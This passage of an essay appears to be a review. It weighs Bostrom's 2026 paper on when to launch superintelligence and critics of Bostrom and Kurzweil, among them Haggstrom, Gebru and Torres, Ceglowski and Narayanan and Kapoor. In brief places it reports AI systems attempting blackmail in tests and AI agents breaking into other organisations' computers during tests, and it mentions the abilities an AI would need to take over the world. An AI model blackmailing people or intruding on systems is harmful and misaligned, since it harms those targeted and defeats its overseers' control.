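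A commenter fairly objected that much of the list describes pauses that fail, such as bans that other countries ignore, and so doesn't show that a successful pause would be bad. Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely each failure is or make a similar list of what could go wrong if developers hurried. He does say that the paper doesn't support any particular policy on its own, and that campaigns for a pause might do some good even if they failed, for instance by attracting money for safety research.

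### Critics of the premise

The most common objection is that Bostrom shouldn't have left out future generations. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom counts Bostrom among the greatest influences on his thinking about AI, but calls the push to speed up AI development abhorrent in present circumstances. He calls the passage in which Bostrom limits himself to existing people a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom tell anyone who finds the advice reckless that he was only working out what one moval view implies. Haggstrom thinks Bostrom is still responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leave the one that includes future generations for a later time that may never come.

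Haggstrom has also criticized Bostrom for the opposite extreme. In 2013 Bostrom wrote that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives. Haggstrom wrote in a 2016 book that he felt extremely uneasy about politicians taking this literally. His two complaints are consistent, since both times he worries that someone will act on a calculation that takes one moral view to its limit.

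One commenter argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on any small chance of immortality, since they were all going to die too, and humanity would probably have gone extinct long ago. This is a strong objection to using the person-affecting view as the only guide, because people who risk everyone's future to save themselves are ignoring something important. It doesn't show that the view deserves no weight, since letting billions die for the sake of people who may never exist also ignores something important.

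Bostrom replied in the comment thread on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he would not argue that this is "the correct stance" or the one he would endorse all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that studying the parts separately helps. He also pointed out that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on people who will live centuries from now. The commenter answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding whether there are any, which is what Bostrom's model assumes.

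Another reader tested how much the conclusion depends on this assumption by supposing that people alive now would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, purely self-interested people do best to launch after eight months, which gives them a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If they accept 1,008 years instead, they can wait 11 years, and the risk at launch falls from about 19% to about 6%. Across the paper's basic scenarios, the 10% sacrifice lengthened every wait to at least four years, and many to between 10 and 20.

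This seems to be the most useful criticism, because it doesn't require anyone to accept the argument of *Astronomical Waste*. Most people care at least a little about what happens after they die, and that is enough to remove the case for launching immediately. Waiting is also only a modest loss for people who can expect to live for a thousand years.

### What people want, and who decides

Even among people alive now, length and quality of life aren't all that matters. Some commenters said people also want their children to be happy and the world to carry on. Bostrom discusses concern for relatives in the paper and thinks it mostly cancels out, because grandparents who would wait for their grandchildren's sake are balanced by grandchildren who would hurry for their grandparents'. But this argument covers only relatives who are already alive.

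Haggstrom doubts that most people would recognize the preferences in the model as their own. He thinks that if asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, they would reject the question, and certainly wouldn't answer 95% or even 20%. He argues that a solid majority of the world's population should give informed consent before anyone takes such a gamble, and he is shocked that Bostrom never mentions consent. Bostrom told a commenter who raised a similar point that his analysis is meant to inform whoever decides, as a doctor's figures inform a patient. That answers the charge that he wants experts to choose for everyone, but the patient in the surgery example can refuse the operation, while people who don't want superintelligence can't avoid the risk if somebody else builds it.

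People would also have good reasons to disagree about the date. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should generally prefer an earlier launch than the young and comfortable. He argues that the best date moves closer if governments give extra weight to the worst off. He rejects an argument for waiting, that people who reach about 70 have had a full life and gain little from more years. He thinks a long life seems complete mainly when old age brings illness and loneliness, and he assumes that medicine would restore people's youth. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year to spend the rest in excellent health.

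Bostrom's averages assume that everyone would get the long life. One commenter asked what would happen if only the 3,000 or so billionaires got it. The average lifespan would then barely change, and almost any risk would be too high. Another reader noticed a footnote in which Bostrom lets the risk stand for the share of people who die instead of the chance that everyone dies. By the first model's arithmetic, killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest could live 1,400 years would be about as good as a 97% chance of extinction, although most people would find the killing monstrous.

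Bostrom replied that the model only calculates when life expectancy rises, and that it would be misleading to call such a risk acceptable. He added that deliberately killing people may be wrong for reasons that don't apply to allowing technology to develop. The distinction is reasonable, but it means life expectancy can't settle whether to launch, and most of the paper is about versions of that measure.

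The models also leave out outcomes worse than death. A commenter worried that whoever controlled a superintelligence might use it to rule everyone else forever. Adding such outcomes could greatly lower the acceptable risk, depending on how likely and how bad they are. Bostrom's simplification also errs in the other direction, because a misaligned superintelligence might take over without killing everyone, and he counts only the deaths.

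### Other ways to live longer

The surgery comparison works only if the patient has no other treatment. Several commenters suggested cryonics, which means freezing people after death. If it worked, people who died during a delay might still have a chance of a long life. Others suggested ordinary research on ageing.

Bostrom agreed that progress in either cryonics or ageing research would be a good reason to wait longer. He thinks there is some chance that existing methods of freezing preserve people well enough, but so few people have signed up that he sees formidable social obstacles. Research on ageing has been slow, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He takes that possibility as another reason to pause late.

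In Bostrom's example, if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years with less risk of dying than ten years of waiting carries today. One commenter rightly complained that Bostrom never estimates the chance of such a breakthrough, although he models eight scenarios for safety research. In his main tables, he assumes that mortality never improves without superintelligence, which is the assumption most favourable to launching soon.

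Bostrom also pointed out that waiting exposes people to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other disasters that could ruin their lives even if humanity eventually recovered. He said that if people could somehow become safe, individually and collectively, even the person-affecting view would favour a much slower and more cautious approach.

### Whether he changed his mind

The 2026 paper surprised readers who knew Bostrom as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk, but his earlier work never simply favoured delay. In his 2003 paper on the ethics of advanced AI, he argued that people would probably have to take the risk of building superintelligence sooner or later, and that it could then protect them from other dangers, such as nanotechnology weapons. He concluded that the overall risk would be lowest if developers built it as soon as they could, with great care. This is an argument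 for speed even if everyone who might ever live counts, because delay can add other risks while reducing the risk from AI.

In the last sentence of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called reducing existential risk our principal moral priority "at least from an impersonal and secular perspective". He did not claim that it is the priority on every moral view. The 2026 paper starts from a different perspective, and by Haggstrom's account Bostrom hasn't withdrawn his view that AI could well cause human extinction.

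Haggstrom sees an earlier hint of the change in *Deep Utopia*, the 2024 book in which Bostrom argues that life could stay meaningful after superintelligence had made work unnecessary. The book bears on one part of the later calculation, because the extra centuries, and the gamble to get them, would be worth much less if people had nothing left to live for. But believing that a good future is possible doesn't settle how soon to try for it, so the book is weak evidence that Bostrom changed his mind about timing. Haggstrom finds another hint in an interview Bostrom gave in October 2025.

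Bostrom has therefore clearly changed his question, but it is less clear that he has changed his mind. His emphasis has also shifted. He originally planned to include the analysis for future generations, but he left it out to keep the paper from growing even longer, and says it might never get done. He also states some conclusions without repeating that they depend on counting only existing people. For example, he calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence in his conclusion without adding that condition. In the version of the paper on his website, he writes that it "becomes clear" that people's life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon, while in the version he posted for discussion he writes only that this "becomes plausible".

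## Objections to both as a movement

Kurzweil and Bostrom disagree about a great deal, but some critics think they share one outlook, and that it should be judged by its origins and its effects on the people who hold it. Most of these objections don't show that either man's predictions are false, though some are good reasons to rely less on his judgement. The argument that AI will spread slowly, as earlier technologies did, is an objection to the predictions themselves.

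### What they have influenced

Kurzweil's influence on AI companies is hard to judge. Google hired him as a director of engineering, and Singularity University teaches students to think about exponential technologies as he does. Neither fact shows that he changed what Google built, and the language models that Google and its rivals now sell don't use the method he recommended.

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 and ran it until 2024, employing researchers to study human extinction. He reached many more people with *Superintelligence*. In an interview, *Letter from Utopia*, he said that one of his aims was to draw attention to the idea that success in AI would arguably be the most important event in human history. Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Sam Altman recommended the book within about a year, and Musk and Altman helped found OpenAI in 2015.

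A warning about superintelligence may have encouraged people to build it, but this sequence of events doesn't prove that it did. A recommendation shows only that someone thought the book worth reading. Musk and Altman might have started an AI laboratory anyway, and the company DeepMind had been working towards general AI since 2010.

The word "superintelligence" has spread more widely than Bostrom's argument. Nautilus' *How Artificial Intelligence Got Its Name* (2026), by a computer scientist, credits Bostrom's book with bringing the word to a wider audience. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". His reason was unrelated to Bostrom. According to TechCentral.ie's *Trump signs executive order banning the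 term 'AI' in favour of 'SI'*, he thought "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He asked his social media followers to choose between "super" and "superior", and 65% of more than 50,000 chose "super".

Trump's order, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, gives "Super Intelligence" the same legal meaning as the old term. A chess program would presumably count as Super Intelligence under the order, though not under Bostrom's definition. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a new definition, but only Congress can change the one in the statute, as Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains.

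On the same day, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump on safety controls and outside audits. This looks more like something Bostrom might have inspired, but the government had a more recent reason to act. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes rising public concern about safety and an earlier order, in June, that seemed to respond to the cybersecurity risks of the newest models. Bostrom clearly helped shape how powerful people talk about AI, but there is much less evidence that he or Kurzweil changed what those people did.

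### Salvation and apocalypse

In his 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI*, Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared predictions about AI with ancient Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. The ancient writers felt out of place in a corrupt world. They expected God to replace it soon with a perfect one, where believers would live in new and better bodies. Geraci found a similar pattern in Kurzweil and Moravec, who expect people to leave their failing bodies for machines and intelligence to fill the universe.

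Maciej Ceglowski, a programmer who runs a bookmarking website, was ruder in his 2016 talk *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*. He called the belief a religion for atheists, who don't have to believe in God at the outset because they expect to build something just like him. In his account, believers expect an AI that knows everything, can do anything, and will be either kind or the Devil, and they always say that time is short and they need money. Ceglowski joked that tiny machines might one day read his memories and simulate his father, who would always be disappointed in him. Kurzweil seriously plans something similar for his own father.

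The comparison fits Kurzweil better than Bostrom. Kurzweil offers an escape from death, a reunion with the dead and a specific date. Bostrom gives wide ranges of dates, doesn't promise salvation, and has complained that the word "singularity" had picked up millenarian overtones. But Bostrom sometimes uses such language too. Ceglowski quotes a passage in which Bostrom represents the happiness of each future life by a single teardrop of joy and calculates that the tears could refill the Earth's oceans every second for a hundred billion billion millennia.

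A prediction can resemble a religious one and still be true. In an example Ceglowski himself gives, physicists at Los Alamos checked before the first atomic test in 1945 whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. The question was as apocalyptic as anything in Bostrom, and the physicists answered it by calculating the energy of the reactions, without asking what kind of person would worry about it. Ceglowski says they could trust their answer because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody understands intelligence that well, so confident reassurance about AI is as hard to justify as confident prophecy.

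### The charge of a shared ideology

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, made a more serious accusation in a 2024 paper. They use the name TESCREAL for a group of seven overlapping beliefs: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropianism was an early branch of transhumanism, and cosmism looks forward to people spreading through space and merging with technology. Effective altruists try to do the most good they can with their money and careers, and longtermists give great moral weight to the distant future. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru's research institute, DAIR, presents the paper as an explanation of how AGI became a dominant goal in AI.

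Gebru and Torres trace the values behind this goal to the British and American eugenics movements of the twentieth century. They argue that racism, contempt for disabled people and other attitudes of the eugenicists remain widespread among people trying to build AGI. In their view, these attitudes lead to systems that harm marginalized people and concentrate power, while companies use words like "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid accountability.

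Transhumanism has a historical link to eugenics. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularized the word in the 1950s, was a prominent eugenicist. Bostrom came out of the transhumanist movement, and embryo selection is one of the routes to superintelligence he describes. His defenders can reply that parents choosing embryos is very different from governments sterilizing people. His argument about the dangers of AI also doesn't rely on embryo selection.

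It is harder to show that this history explains the harm AI does now. A company that sells biased hiring software may have no interest in the distant future. Its wish to make money and its failure to test the product would be enough to explain the harm. To support their account, Gebru and Torres would need to show that companies with these beliefs cause more harm than similar companies without them.

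In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan asks whether the label is informative. It is a poor guide to policy views, because it covers people who want opposite things. For example, Musk signed the 2023 pause letter and Kurzweil didn't. Gebru and Torres could answer that all of these people still treat AGI as the most important subject in the world, which keeps money and talent flowing towards it. That's a fair point, but the label supports few conclusions beyond it.

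Their practical advice doesn't depend on the history. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which people can write safety rules for, instead of a system meant to know everything. A developer can test a translation program by having it translate, but nobody can list everything a general system might do, so it can't be fully tested. People who find Bostrom's argument frightening have at least as much reason to like this proposal. But the proposal would face the difficulty that Kurzweil raised against Joy, since anyone who kept working on general systems might gain a large advantage.

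Adam Becker, a science writer who trained as an astrophysicist, argues in *More Everything Forever* (2025) that both men's visions of the future have little scientific support and give technology billionaires an excuse to neglect the problems people have now. Ceglowski had made a similar complaint about California, where a rich industry does little for the poor people around it. He remembered the same excuse from life under communism, when the authorities promised that ordinary life would get better once they had fixed the world.

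This objection has force against *Astronomical Waste*, whose reasoning puts a tiny reduction in extinction risk ahead of almost anything a person could do for people alive today. The charge of neglect is weaker against Bostrom's 2026 paper, because it counts only people alive now. But the paper mostly measures their interests in years of life, so losing a job or being refused a loan because of a biased program would barely count.

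### Whether origins and motives matter

Defenders of Kurzweil and Bostrom often reply that where an idea came from, or why people want to believe it, doesn't show that it is false. Philosophers call the mistake of rejecting an idea on these grounds the genetic fallacy. Kurzweil's figures for the price of computing would be just as accurate even if he had collected them only because he hoped to see his father again.

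This reply works better for claims that people can check than for those where they have to rely on somebody's judgement. Ceglowski imagines visitors in strange robes who come to the door and say that a UFO will arrive in two years. After an hour of discussion, their host can't find anything wrong with their case. Ceglowski argues that the host should still not join them, because everything else about them suggests a cult. He says he is easily persuaded himself, and cites the blogger Scott Alexander, who as a young man found one crank history after another convincing until he noticed that they contradicted each other. Alexander concluded that his inability to refute an argument was poor evidence that it was true.

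Some invented numbers show how far this reasoning goes. Suppose that one in a hundred extraordinary claims is true. Every true claim comes with an argument that the listener can't refute, but so do a fifth of the false ones, because clever people defend them. After hearing such an argument, the listener should think the claim has about a 5% chance of being true:

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.2 × 0.99) ≈ 0.05.

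It makes sense to stay sceptical of an argument one can't answer, but even a 5% chance of extinction would justify a lot of work to prevent it. How sceptical listeners end up also depends on which other claims they compare the argument with. Prophecies of the end of the world have all failed so far, while scientists' warnings about new technologies have a mixed record. Since 2016, researchers have also watched AI systems attempt blackmail in tests, which is better evidence than Ceglowski's visitors had.

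Ceglowski also has eleven arguments against superintelligence itself, which the reply about origins doesn't address. Several are jokes with a serious point. For example, Stephen Hawking couldn't have talked a cat into a carrier, and Australian soldiers with machine guns failed to get rid of the emus in the 1930s, which shows that greater intelligence doesn't guarantee winning. But people have driven many other animals to extinction, often without meaning to, and that is much closer to what Bostrom fears. Another of Ceglowski's arguments is that if programmers can't even make a secure webcam, they probably can't design a perfectly safe superintelligence. This helps Bostrom, because it is a reason to worry about superintelligence and doesn't show that nobody will build it.

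He was more perceptive about how AI was developing. He pointed out in 2016 that it was succeeding because companies fed huge amounts of data into fairly simple neural networks, and that nobody could tell which part of a trained network to adjust to make it cleverer. He took this as evidence against rapid self-improvement. It does count against a program quickly making itself smarter by editing its own network, but an AI system could still improve its successor the way engineers do, by writing better training software and choosing better data.

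Motives matter most where Kurzweil and Bostrom chose a number themselves. Kurzweil would be about 97 in 2045, so he has a personal reason to hope for his dates. That is a reason to be wary of the threshold he picked for the singularity and of his decision to count phones in shirt pockets as computers in clothing, but not to doubt his data on computing. The same caution applies to the burst of safety progress that Bostrom assumed in his 2026 paper, though readers can ask for better evidence of it without knowing anything about his motives.

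### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Critics often claim that warnings about extinction distract from harms such as bias and job losses. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in all. They showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, a cause of immediate problems or a source of benefits, then asked about their concerns.

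The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms, which worried them much more to begin with. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* points out that Hoes described the extinction risk as "sci-fi doom" when she announced the study, so any bias the experimenters had probably ran against this result.

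In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. Reading a few headlines is different from years of news coverage, and long-term risks and present problems compete for space on a newspaper's front page even if a reader can worry about both.

Other evidence suggests that the public is hard to distract. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for an advocacy group that tries to interest people in AI policy, report that warnings of extinction haven't led to lasting public action. They found that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If warnings of extinction have so little effect on most people, they can't be drawing much attention away from other problems. In 2026, after years of such warnings, the American backlash against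 AI was still largely about jobs and electricity prices, according to the Hindustan Times. In a poll it cites, 73% of respondents said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

But Ceglowski was mainly worried about the people in charge. In the closing part of his talk, available in (Roughly) Daily's *If everybody contemplates the infinite instead of fixing the drains* (2023), he says that the industry has built a powerful system of social control and left it to people "distracted by a crazy idea". He also accuses them of "AI cosplay", meaning that they imitate the machine they fear. Bostrom lists six skills an AI would need to take over the world, including strategy, hacking and social manipulation, and Ceglowski thinks Silicon Valley's believers use the list as a guide for themselves. His favourite example was Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator.

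One example is weak evidence, and ambitious executives existed long before Bostrom's book. Still, a survey of the public can't rebut this complaint, because its participants weren't deciding how to spend a research budget or what to put in a law. The 2026 accord gives the complaint some support. In Crowell & Moring's summary, the companies promise to monitor their models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, but the examples don't include discrimination or job losses. That doesn't prove distraction, since the companies might have promised nothing about discrimination anyway. A better test would track the money and time that governments, foundations and companies give to each problem, and check whether the resources for one fall when those for the other rise.

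### AI as a normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offered a rival forecast in their April 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*. Thompson (2026) explains in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that by "normal" they meant comparable to electricity, the car and the internet, which changed society enormously without ending it.

Their main argument is that an invention affects the world only after passing through several slower stages. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, Narayanan uses language models as an example. After the model is invented, a company builds a product from it, such as a code editor, and a few early users make simple apps. People reorganize their lives or work to suit the technology only later. A model that does well in tests may not make a useful product. Factory owners took decades to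 get the full benefit of electric motors because they first had to redesign their factories.

If this is right, both Kurzweil and Bostrom pay too much attention to the first stage. Kurzweil's curve for the price of computing is of little use in predicting how quickly hospitals or law firms will change, which is consistent with the fact that Nordhaus did not find an acceleration in the economic data. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. They argue that a very capable system can do only what people give it the means and permission to do, and they expect people to be slow to hand over anything dangerous.

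In the forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a critic doubts that "normal" is the right word. The critic describes an interview in which Narayanan foresees chief executives handing over most or all of their big decisions to AI systems. Such systems would need much of the general ability that people have. The objection is partly about a label, but an executive who always accepts a machine's advice because it is better than their own has only nominal control. Narayanan and Kapoor's position therefore depends on people keeping real control over systems that know more than they do, and slow adoption alone doesn't ensure that.

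The events of 2026 challenge the same part of their argument. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other organizations' computers during tests, without anyone first having to buy a product or reorganize a company. Slow adoption offers little protection against a system that can cause harm from inside the laboratory. It also would not necessarily slow AI research, because the companies that build the systems can use them in their own work immediately.

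Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the companies found the intrusions and stopped them, and that organizations already defend themselves against hackers. That is true so far. Their forecast for the wider economy also still looks reasonable, since offices and factories can take decades to change however good the models are. But if AI systems began to speed up their own development, the first signs would appear inside a few companies, probably long before they showed up in productivity statistics. Narayanan and Kapoor say in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that they plan to finish a book on their position in late 2026 and publish it in 2027.
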